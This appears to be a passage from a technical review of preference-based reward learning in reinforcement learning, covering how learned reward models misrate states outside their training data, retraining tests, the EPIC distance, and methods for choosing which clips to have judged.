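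Even with unlimited judgments, accuracy misses some errors because it measures only which clip won, not the margin. A single step that scores 0.5 too high will rarely change which clip wins, however much an agent could gain by holding the posture from that step. Accuracy also weights states by how common they are in the buffer, while a policy trained on the scores may end up in a small subset of those states.

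### High accuracy and failed policies

Tien and colleagues show how large this gap can be. They studied three simulated tasks: Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target; Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. They generated trajectories from an expert policy with between 0 and 100 percent random action mixed in, and a script compared the trajectories by their true reward. The researchers fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons, froze it, and trained a new policy on it for a million steps.

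| Task | Test accuracy | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward | Learned return of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the reward model gives the worse policy a higher return than the good one on every task. The fault therefore lies in the reward model rather than in training, which correctly maximized the modeled reward.

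The researchers traced the errors by calculating how the predicted reward responds to each input, a technique from Michaud and colleagues. In the Reacher data, faster joint movement went along with slightly higher reward, and the reward model learned a small positive slope for speed. This slope hardly mattered at the speeds in the training data, but the new policy folded its arm and spun at speeds far beyond that range, which produced a large predicted reward. In Feeding, nearly all trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance between spoon and mouth closely tracks the true distance. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance, so the predicted reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head.

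More data from the same source helped some tasks more than others. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 5.7 to 60.3 percent, but in Itch Scratching it rose from 0 to 1.3 percent. Higher validation accuracy did not reliably lead to a better policy either. When the scripted judge made errors, some reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5 percent accuracy that were trained on less data.

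The new policy also did badly on a fourth task, making a cheetah run. With the largest dataset, its true return was 1,237, against 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. Unlike in the other tasks, the reward model gave the better policy the higher return, 816 against 191, so the failure came from policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute this difference to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a number the reward model receives directly.

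None of these experiments rescored a replay buffer from earlier training, but they show that a reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still severely overrate states just outside the judged ones. A large buffer contains many such states. Testing the parts of the buffer would probably catch the spinning arm once the agent had begun to spin, because the buffer would then contain recent, unsupported and overrated spinning states. Catching the error doesn't guarantee a repair. In a further experiment, the researchers added comparisons with trajectories from the newest policy over 50 rounds, but the policy stayed poor even though test error stayed very low.

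### Retraining on a frozen reward model

Tien and colleagues use a form of the retraining test, which freezes the reward model, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and scores that policy by the true reward. The test finds errors that may not appear in any sample of stored clips, because the new policy explores during training and learns whatever behavior the reward model scores highly.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, applied the test to nine video games. Their off-policy agent learned from a replay buffer that held no rewards. The current reward model computed them from the stored screens, which had the same effect as the rescoring PEBBLE used three years later. After training with 6,800 comparisons per game, the researchers froze the reward model from their best run and trained a new agent on it for 50 million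 steps.

A new agent trained with a finished, frozen reward model did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, although a fixed reward model might seem easier to learn from than a changing one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Predicted reward in these three games rose steeply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of this kind only with frozen reward models. They think the continuing judgments prevent it during normal training, but Tien and colleagues added comparisons over 50 rounds and did not fix the problem.

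Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against true reward during play by a fully trained agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on scripted comparisons matched the true score well. However, the plot covered only states that a competent agent visits, so it doesn't show the model's error on the different states that a new agent visits first.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on the retraining test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Their training procedure is close to PEBBLE's, including the rescoring, but omits the exploratory pre-training.

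Their first experiment used the running cheetah. A scripted judge made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the original agent's total training budget from 1 million to 8 million steps, so 20,000 to 160,000 steps passed between rounds. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward model. With larger budgets, the original agent earned a higher true return, but the new agents earned a lower one.

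The judged clips suggest a reason, since most of them had a high true reward in an 8-million-step run but covered the range more evenly in a 1-million-step run. If the cheetah needed a million steps to learn to run well, for example, all 2,000 comparisons in the shorter run would fall within that period, but only about 250 in the longer run would. The other 1,750 would compare good running with slightly better running. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model then overfits to the high-reward region and gives poor guidance to a policy that starts with random movements. Tien and colleagues' results on the cheetah are compatible with this, since they deliberately used data ranging from random to expert behaviour and their reward model broadly ranked the policies correctly.

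A new policy starts out with the same kind of clumsy movement that fills the oldest part of a replay buffer. If the final reward model can't guide a new policy, its scores on the original agent's early steps are probably wrong too, although the study didn't measure them. Still, the original agent performed well while its critic trained on a buffer that contained those scores. The agent no longer needed guidance in the early states, because earlier versions of the reward model had already guided it through them. A failed retraining test therefore shows that the reward model is unreliable, but the agent trained alongside it may still be good.

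The second experiment isolates the scoring error. In the "stay inside" environment, a wall with a gap two cells wide divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half. The agent earns reward for being inside. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the judged clips contained little from the outside half, and the reward model's scores for those cells were close to arbitrary. Some were higher than any score inside. The researchers then calculated a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward, which leads straight to such cells. With a single reward model, some retrained agents did much better than their originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of a five-member ensemble, every retrained agent did at least as well as its original. The ensemble hardly changed the original agents' performance, so its benefit was visible only after retraining.

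Averaging helps because the ensemble members make different errors where data are missing. Suppose the best score inside the region covered by data is 10, true rewards outside it are all 0, and each network's errors there have a standard deviation of 4. The highest of 200 independent errors would be about 11, which is above the best score inside. Averaging five networks with independent errors would cut the standard deviation to 1.8 and the highest score outside to about 5. The gain is smaller in practice because the networks learn from the same judgments and share much of the same bias.

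McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks and true rewards are simple, and that the cheetah's reward is essentially linear in what the reward model receives. They don't know whether the failures in Atari have the same cause, or whether less training between judgments and larger ensembles would help at a larger scale. The budget effect did not appear in a 10 by 10 grid, where more training steps did not significantly hurt the retrained agents. They suggest that such a small environment leaves little room for gradual decline, because the original agent either finds the best policy in every round or explores too little for reward learning to work at all.

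The retraining test can fail a good reward model or pass a bad one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward model fails the test if policy training goes wrong. The cheetah in Tien and colleagues' experiments is an example. Their remedy is to compare the predicted returns of the retrained policy and a policy known to be better. If the better policy also has the higher predicted return, the reward model has at least ranked the two correctly, and failing the test is only weak evidence against it. Outside a benchmark, where no policy trained on the true reward exists, the retrained policy can be compared with the original agent instead, and people can judge which behaves better.

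A bad reward model can also pass the test. Suppose the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent that can reach A goes there, so the test doesn't detect the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent chooses C, the worst option. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that the model correctly rescores stored states that the new policy had no reason to visit.

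Whether the retraining test is worth running depends on how the reward model will be used. McKinney and colleagues accept that someone who only needs a policy for the exact training environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward model. That option doesn't exist in offline learning, where every policy is trained from scratch on a frozen reward model, so retraining is the intended use as well as the test.

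### The distance between two reward functions

When the true reward is available, as in a benchmark, one can compare the learned reward with it directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work well, because judgments don't determine the learned reward's scale or offset, and two rewards that look quite different can have the same best policies. For example, potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, and this doesn't change the best policies. The added terms cancel along a trajectory except for one that depends on the starting state, which no policy can change.

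Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, to ignore all these differences. It first removes any shaping. For a reward that depends only on state and action, the corrected version is

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r(s',A)] - \mathbb{E}[r(s,A)] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r(S,A)]$$

where $S$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards over a set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

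$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. A distance of 0.21 corresponds to a correlation of 0.91.

Unlike accuracy, EPIC accounts for the size of errors and works on single transitions, so a clip's total can't mask an overrated step. It is also quick, with a rough calculation of all the distances taking 17 seconds for a simple task in which an agent moves along a line. But measuring a learned reward's error this way requires the true reward, and people usually learn rewards from judgments because they don't have it. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a substitute, such as a reward model trained on a much larger set of human data. The learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the substitute plus the substitute's distance from the true reward.

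Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(r,\hat r)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the learned reward. $K$ corresponds to the coverage ratio $C$ from the previous section, but it has to hold for both policies and at every time step. With $K = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $\lVert r\rVert_2\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$ is 80,000. The bound is therefore too loose to be of much practical use, and $D_{\text{EPIC}}$ is more useful for ranking reward models.

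*STARC* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, raises the more basic objection that the bound limits a policy's absolute loss of reward, while a user wants to know the loss relative to what the policy could have gained. The paper proves that EPIC gives no guarantee on relative loss, and that a large EPIC distance doesn't imply a large worst-case regret.

The choice of coverage distribution can matter more than either objection. Gleave and colleagues compared several reward functions in a maze where the agent has to go around a wall. They computed each distance three times, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward. AIRL, which appears in two of the rows, learns rewards from demonstrations.

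| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

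The four learned rewards rank the same in every column, and those with lower distances produced better policies. (The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well, with returns between −5.1 and −5.4, but these rewards also failed a retraining test.) The researchers built the last reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one remote state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random and expert policies almost never go there, so Mirage looks like the best reward in the table when their transitions are used, yet a policy trained on it is among the worst. Only the mixture, which gets around the wall and then strays, visits that state often enough to reveal the error.

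Mirage is artificial, but Tien and colleagues found a similar reversal in learned rewards. They compared a larger and a smaller reward network by their distance from the true reward. On the states used for reward learning, the larger network was slightly closer (0.210 against 0.233). On the states the new policy visited, its distance rose to 0.707, which means no correlation with the true reward, while the smaller network's rose to 0.598. Errors in the comparisons had a similar effect. On the training states, reward models trained on faulty comparisons were closer to the true reward than models trained on perfect ones (0.136 against 0.165), but on the policy's states they were further from it (0.164 against 0.130).

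Measuring distance on the training states can sometimes reveal a faulty reward model. In a version of the feeding task that hid the food particles from the reward model, its distance on those states was 0.684, compared with 0.165 for a model with full information. Their policies had success rates of 4.0 and 97.3 percent, respectively. A missing input distorts the reward everywhere, so it shows up under any coverage distribution, whereas an extrapolation error shows up only on states where the model extrapolates.

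For a rescored buffer, it therefore makes sense to compute EPIC separately on the preference buffer, on each part of the replay buffer, and on the transitions of a retrained policy. A single figure for the whole buffer has the same problem as Mirage, because a few badly overrated transitions among a million barely change a correlation. The EPIC distance can also grow without retrained agents performing worse. In McKinney and colleagues' small grid, distances from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 training steps, but the retrained agents kept performing well.

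### Language models and other models' responses

Reward models for language models face the same shift. Here the state is a prompt and the action is a response. The reward model usually learns from comparisons between responses that one model wrote, then scores responses from a policy that training has moved away from that model. The responses in a benchmark may come from neither. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on such a benchmark may be misleading if the current policy's responses differ substantially from the benchmark's.

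*RewardBench 2* (2025) supports the warning with training results. It tested reward models in best-of-N selection and in PPO. In best-of-N selection, the reward model picks one of several responses from a fixed language model, so the responses being scored don't drift. PPO, an on-policy reinforcement learning method, changes the language model itself. Reward models that were not matched to the policy, or that had learned from a different range of prompts, scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection but did less well in PPO. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a similar reversal for language models that write out a verdict. Those that reasoned before answering had higher validation accuracy at every size studied, but when the policy trained on verdicts about its own newest responses, those that answered at once usually produced the better policy, according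 to a separate reference judge.

Both results show that a reward model with higher accuracy on a fixed test can be worse for training. They don't measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when it switches from scoring one model's responses to scoring another's, and factors other than this shift could contribute to the reversals. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) attributes the weakness of traditional reward models to the shift, arguing that they perform well mainly within their training distribution. As evidence, it reports that its own method predicted human preferences better than five established reward models. But that method is also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the responses came from.

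*RMGAP* (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could follow diverse preferences, holding correctness constant and varying style. The best model reached a pairwise accuracy of only 69.97 percent. This low figure is easy to misread here because it reflects a change in what users want, whereas rescoring involves a change in the behaviour that the model has to score.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more data from the original model may not be enough. If a network can't represent human preferences exactly, training places its errors where the training responses are rare. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the weights that fit best on the original model's responses and $\theta^*$ the weights that fit best on the current policy's. On the current policy's responses, $\theta^\circ$ generally has a higher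 loss than $\theta^*$, and never a lower one, even with unlimited comparisons. If the network could represent the preferences exactly, the same weights would be best for both sets of responses.

They correct the reward model by giving each old comparison a weight, the probability of its two responses under the current policy divided by their probability under the original model:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

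where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each response, the comparison counts nine times.

Applying the same weights to held-out comparisons could give an estimate of the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses, with no new judgments. The estimate becomes unreliable when a few pairs carry most of the weight. If 10 of 500 pairs have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the test is only about as informative as one with 22 equally weighted pairs. The problem is worse for stored robot trajectories, because a clip's weight is the product of the ratios for every action in it. If the old policy never took an action, there are no stored examples of that action to reweight, and only a fresh judgment can show whether the score is right.

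## Choosing which behaviour to have judged and which to replay

On the walker task, the budget allows only 10 new comparisons every 20,000 steps. Each can use clips of the agent's recent behaviour or clips from the rest of the buffer. Recent clips reveal errors that will steer the next policy update, while the others reveal errors in the much larger set of old states, which the reward model also rescores. The critic bound supports choosing recent clips, but it assumes the critic is accurate, and the critic learns from the old states too.

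PEBBLE's usual rule is to pick the pairs of clips on which the ensemble disagrees most, which is meant to make the reward model accurate everywhere. In earlier experiments, such rules were often barely better than choosing clips at random. Hu and colleagues set out to explain why.

### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

Their simplest example is a point that moves across a flat square from (1, 1) to (10, 10), by at most one unit in each direction per step. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal. The judge compares only eight pairs of five-step clips, one pair per session, and so sees at most 80 steps. The researchers ran PEBBLE with three ways of choosing the clips: at random, by ensemble disagreement, and from the most recent behaviour. Every run started with a random pair. After that, the random and disagreement rules mostly picked clips from parts of the square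 that the current policy did not visit. The agent learned markedly better with recent clips.

An agent that already heads for the goal but weaves on the way needs feedback that favours straight paths over weaving ones. Comparing two clips from a far corner may improve the reward model there, but it uses an eighth of the budget and does not correct the weaving. The reward learned from recent clips did not match the true one, but the researchers consider this an advantage because the learned reward discouraged detours more strictly than the distance to the goal does.

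They then looked for the same mismatch on three larger tasks, walker walking, walker running and cheetah running. At each session they calculated the likelihood of the chosen clips under the current policy. The likelihood was low for the clips PEBBLE chose and much higher for clips from recent trajectories. Choosing clips from recent trajectories, with no other change to PEBBLE, also raised the return considerably on all three tasks.

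Hu and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is the key cause of wasted feedback, but the experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. Recent clips helped, but they differ from old ones in more than likelihood. For instance, they tend to show more competent behaviour, so the reward model learns finer distinctions among good movements. Likelihood is also usually calculated from the policy's probabilities for the recorded actions, in which case it measures how likely the policy is to repeat those actions in those states, but not how likely it is to reach them.

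### What recent questions gained

The full method, QPA (for Query-Policy Alignment), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. The questions come from the 10 most recent trajectories (30 or 60 for the robot-arm tasks). QPA picks clips from them at random, so it needs only one reward model instead of an ensemble of three.
2. Half of each training batch for the agent comes from those same recent trajectories, and the other half from the whole buffer.
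3. Each judged pair of 50-step clips yields 20 pairs of shorter snippets, 35 to 45 steps long, which inherit the judge's answer. This stretches the budget, at the risk of a wrong label when the steps that decided the comparison fall outside the snippet.

The table compares QPA with PEBBLE and SURF. SURF adds pseudo-labels to PEBBLE by using the reward model's high-confidence predictions on unjudged pairs as extra training labels. The figures are means and standard deviations over five runs of the true return or success rate at the end of training.

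| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 |
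| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 |
| Door-unlock (success, %) | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 |
| Drawer-open (success, %) | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 |

QPA has the highest mean in every row, but some of its leads could be due to chance. Assuming the spreads come from five independent runs, QPA leads PEBBLE by more than four standard errors on the walking task with 100 comparisons, and leads SURF by about two. With 150 comparisons, its lead over SURF is only half a standard error. On the two robot-arm tasks, QPA leads PEBBLE by 6 or 7 points with a standard error of around 25, which is no evidence of a difference.

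The advantage over PEBBLE shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. On the walking task it falls from 467 points with 60 comparisons to 292 with 150, and on the running quadruped it falls from 237 with 600 to 86 with 1,000. This fits the idea that asking about recent behaviour helps mainly by wasting fewer comparisons, which matters most when there are few of them.

The table combines three changes, so it can't show how much the choice of questions contributes. Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time. Recent questions helped on their own, and combining them with recent replay was essential to the method's success. Recent replay alone helped slightly on some tasks, and the snippets usually helped.

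They also tested a compromise, drawing 20 or 50 percent of the questions from the entire replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. On the walking task, 20 percent is two of the ten questions in each session. Both versions performed worse on the locomotion tasks. The researchers' explanation is that sampling from the whole buffer turns up useful high-reward behaviour only by chance. This is a reason not to spread questions at random, but selecting old states with suspiciously high scores would not depend on chance in the same way.

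All of these comparisons came from a script. In a smaller test on the cheetah, two people gave 100 judgments, and QPA again learned more efficiently than PEBBLE. The script scores only forward speed, so it ranks a cheetah that slides along on its back above one that stands still, while people rank them the other way around. Agents trained on the human judgments moved more naturally.

### Replaying recent experience more often

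Better rewards on recent states help only if the critic trains on those states often enough. On the walking task, the buffer holds about 190,000 steps at the last session, and about 10,000 of them come from the 10 most recent trajectories, again assuming 1,000-step episodes. A uniform batch of 1,024 steps then contains about 54 recent ones. Half-recent replay raises this to about 539, ten times as many. The number of older steps falls from 970 to 485, so their rewards still affect the critic, but half as much.

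The judged share of the batch hardly changes. Ten comparisons cover at most 1,000 of the 10,000 recent steps, so even right after the last session only about 80 steps in a batch come from judged clips, up from 54. Any benefit must therefore come mostly from states that resemble the judged ones. The recent window also moves on between sessions, and by 10,000 steps after a session it contains no judged clips. For the 10,000 steps before the next session, half of every batch is new behaviour that no judge has seen. The reward model has to extrapolate to this behaviour too, though from behaviour that is at most 30,000 steps older.

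Hu and colleagues found that performance dropped when the recent share of the batch was zero and was about the same at 80 percent as at 50. They also tried windows of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories, and generally favour 10. A window of 50 brought no improvement on the running quadruped, presumably because it includes trajectories from policies that behaved quite differently. Clips from a very small window may be so alike that comparing them provides little information.

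Once the judgments run out, QPA returns to uniform replay. In a walking run of 500,000 steps, old experience would therefore regain its full weight for the last 310,000 steps. Early in training on some quadruped tasks, QPA overtook an agent trained on the true reward, but it stagnated when feedback stopped. With more judgments spread over the whole run, it ended with a higher score than that agent on the quadruped running task. A reward model fitted closely to current behaviour seems to need updating as that behaviour changes, although having more judgments would also have helped by itself.

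### Exploring where the next update may go

Recent trajectories show what the policy has just done, but the next update may move it to something new. If no judge has seen the slightly longer strides that the walker could take, the reward model may overrate them, and the policy will shift towards them before a judge can correct the error.

In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were reliable on trajectories similar to those in the preference buffer but less reliable on unfamiliar ones that the policy produced while exploring. These errors do the most harm near the current policy, where they directly misguide the next update.

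Their method, Proximal Policy Exploration (PPE), extends exploration into regions near the policy that the agent has sampled too little, so the longer strides enter the buffer while the policy is still close to its old gait. It then draws questions from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories. The unfamiliar ones widen the coverage of the preference buffer, and the familiar ones help keep the reward model accurate where it already works. Across continuous control tasks, Zhu and colleagues report that PPE made better use of both judgments and environment steps than the methods they compared it with. An earlier version of the work, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also reports experiments in which deliberately diverse feedback substantially improved efficiency.

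PPE and QPA agree that judgments should be about behaviour near the current policy. They seem to disagree about unfamiliar clips, but much of this comes from measuring distance from different things. In QPA, a bad question is about behaviour far from the policy, while in PPE, an unfamiliar trajectory is one far from the preference buffer. The longer stride is close to the policy and far from the preference buffer, so it is a good question under both methods. The questions drawn from the whole replay buffer that hurt QPA were mostly about behaviour far from the policy, so that result doesn't count against PPE.

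The two groups differ on how to find new behaviour. Hu and colleagues leave this to SAC, which rewards the policy for staying random, and performance fell when they removed that reward. They argue that choosing questions in order to explore wastes feedback. Zhu and colleagues deliberately manage the coverage of the preference buffer. Their approach is more convincing where SAC's small random variations rarely produce the behaviour that the next update will favour.

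*PB²* (2025) raises a further problem with following a single policy. The clips become more alike, so the reward model learns from less diverse examples, and people judging nearly identical clips often contradict themselves. *PB²* addresses this by training a population of policies. Most experiments don't show these contradictions because they use scripted judges, which can add up true rewards and separate two clips that no person could tell apart. In Hu and colleagues' human test, people could skip pairs they found hard, and skipped pairs did not count towards the 100.

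Age is also only a rough guide to what the policy still does. The walker may still use a stride from a clip recorded 50,000 steps ago, and may never repeat a stumble from its last trajectory. *Policy Likelihood-based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* raises the same problem of outdated questions as Hu and colleagues, but selects clips by their likelihood under the current policy rather than by their age.

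With language models, the conflict between judging recent behaviour and judging stored behaviour can disappear. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (2024) trains an evaluation model to score a large set of new responses. An evaluator trained on the original seed data may be unreliable on these responses, and the seed data lean towards high scores. Balancing the scores would have left less than 20 percent of the seed examples for training. The paper instead picks prompts at random, generates responses with the current policy, obtains scores for them, and uses those scores to train the evaluator, which labels the rest. The judged responses are then a random sample of the set that needs scoring. This is not true of a replay buffer, because most of what needs scoring there came from earlier policies.

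### Choosing questions in a fixed dataset

In an offline dataset, recent clips matter no more than older ones, because no policy is acting while the judge answers. The clips may also come from agents that were doing a different task. The rule for choosing which clips to have judged therefore needs a criterion other than recency.

Shin and colleagues call their method OPRL, for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning. It cuts random pairs of clips out of the dataset, estimates how useful an answer about each pair would be, and asks about the most useful one. They tried two ways of estimating this. Disagreement counts votes. If a fraction $p$ of the reward models predicts that the first clip wins, the score is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when all agree and highest when they split evenly. Information gain also takes account of how sure each model is:

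$$I = H(Y \mid \mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(Y \mid \theta, \mathcal{D})\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the judge's answer, $\mathcal{D}$ is the data so far, $\theta$ is the weights of one reward model, and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. The first term is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of their individual predictions.

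Suppose two of four models give the first clip a 51 percent chance and the other two give it 49. The vote is evenly split, so disagreement is at its maximum of 0.25, but the information gain is almost zero, because no model has a firm view that an answer could refute. If the chances are 95 and 5 percent instead, disagreement is still 0.25 but the information gain is 0.71 bits. (The version of PEBBLE that Hu and colleagues ran uses the variance of the predicted probabilities, which does separate the two cases.)

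The researchers also compared two ways to produce the varying predictions. An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights, while dropout trains a single network and randomly switches off parts of its last layer each time it scores a clip. Ensembles with the plain vote did best overall, despite the theoretical appeal of information gain.

In one demonstration, the dataset recorded a simulated robot moving between random points in a five-by-three grid maze. The user wanted it to circle the maze anticlockwise without stopping, but no stored clip contained a full lap. After a small number of well-chosen comparisons, the reward model scored the right direction of travel highly all around the maze, and offline training stitched the fragments into continuous laps. Because the policy's overall behaviour was unlike anything in the dataset, comparisons that simply mirrored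 the data would have been a poor guide to what it needed.

*OPRIDE* (2026) criticises disagreement for much the same reason that Hu and colleagues do: it can spend questions on parts of the state space that don't matter to the best policy. Its own rule compares values instead of rewards. It trains several reward models on resampled comparisons and then a separate value function $V_i$ on the scores of each. For every candidate pair of trajectories it calculates

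$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

and asks about the pair with the largest result. If $V_1$ rates two trajectories at 60 and 50 and $V_2$ rates them at 45 and 55, the result is 20, and an answer will count against one of the two. If $V_2$ rates them at 80 and 70, the result is zero. The value functions then differ only by a constant, which no comparison could settle anyway.

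Values also include the reward that follows a clip. Suppose two reward models differ by 0.1 per step on a pose that the agent can hold forever, and by 6 points in total on a tumble that it passes through once. Over a 50-step clip, the gap is 5 points for the pose and 6 for the tumble, so the tumble looks more uncertain. Over an unlimited future with $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap for the pose grows to 10. Small reward errors add up while a pose is held, so it is sensible to ask about held poses. Using values takes extra computation, because the reward models and value functions need updating after every answer.

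The theoretical version of the rule collects all policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far, then asks about the two whose values are most uncertain. It therefore focuses on policies the agent might end up with, rather than on its current policy as Hu and colleagues do. The paper argues that this takes fewer questions because the set of optimal value functions is often much simpler than the set of possible rewards.

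*OPRIDE* reports strong results with as few as ten comparisons on tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, and better performance than earlier methods across locomotion, manipulation and navigation. Part of this may come from its variable discount factor, which, after the comparisons have been collected, limits the effect of steps that the reward model overrates. Shin and colleagues also found that on many standard offline datasets, setting every reward to zero barely hurts the policy. Success with few comparisons is less impressive on those datasets, so any claim about ten comparisons should include a zero-reward baseline.

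### What old regions lose

Early states still get some judgments when questions are near-policy. The walker's flailing was recent behaviour early in training, so it was judged then, and the preference buffer keeps those comparisons permanently. QPA therefore has some judgments from every stage of training. But old states get no further correction, even though every new version of the reward model rescores them.

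This leaves three gaps. The first is behaviour that never came up for judgment. On the walking task, QPA draws its questions at each session only from the last 10,000 steps, and sessions are 20,000 steps apart, so about half of all experience is never eligible. If the half-stumble happened between two of these windows, no question could include it. In PEBBLE, with a window of 100 trajectories, each step stays eligible for about five sessions.

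A second problem is that a correct score can become wrong later. The reward model may rate the half-stumble correctly at first, then overrate it after learning that a similar forward lean is good in a fast stride. New training can change the scores of all states, but new questions can only reveal the changes in states near those the current policy visits.

The third concerns the reward level of whole regions. When both clips in a pair come from the same short window, the judge compares flailing with flailing and, much later, walking with walking. Like test pairs from a single part of the buffer, these comparisons can't reveal an error that all flailing steps share. A network with shared weights will usually learn to some extent that walking is better, but no judgment compares the two directly. Pairing a recent clip with an old one would provide that comparison, and half of each pair would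 still show current behaviour.

None of these studies appears to have measured how much harm the gaps do. Hu and colleagues report returns, success rates and the likelihood of the chosen clips, but not the reward error on old stored states. Zhu and colleagues test reward models outside the distribution of the preference buffer, but on trajectories from new exploration. The closest evidence is the test in which QPA drew 20 or 50 percent of its questions from the whole buffer. Those questions could cover old states, and random pairs from the whole buffer would often have compared early behaviour with late behaviour. The return still fell, so on those tasks any benefit from correcting old scores was smaller than the harm from asking fewer questions about behaviour close to the current policy's.

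That result covers only the agent in training. It doesn't show that the rescored buffer is accurate enough to reuse as an offline dataset, or that the final reward model could train a new policy. A new policy would begin with clumsy movements, the behaviour on which the reward model has gone longest without correction. In a benchmark, the loss of accuracy on older experience could be measured without human judgments. One would train the same agent once with questions about recent behaviour and once with questions drawn from the whole buffer, then have both final reward models score the same stored steps. After adjusting for scale and offset, one would compare the scores with the true reward separately for each age of experience.

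## Penalizing rewards the model is unsure of

New comparisons can correct only a small part of a replay buffer, and an offline dataset may never get any more of them. Rescoring can also lower the predicted reward for stored steps that the reward model has little evidence about, which gives the policy less reason to pursue them. Most methods estimate how much evidence there is from the disagreement within an ensemble.

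### Where the disagreement comes from

*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical ensemble for PEBBLE, in which three networks start from different random weights and train on the same comparisons in different random batches. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) also give each network its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the data with replacement, so some comparisons appear twice and others not at all.

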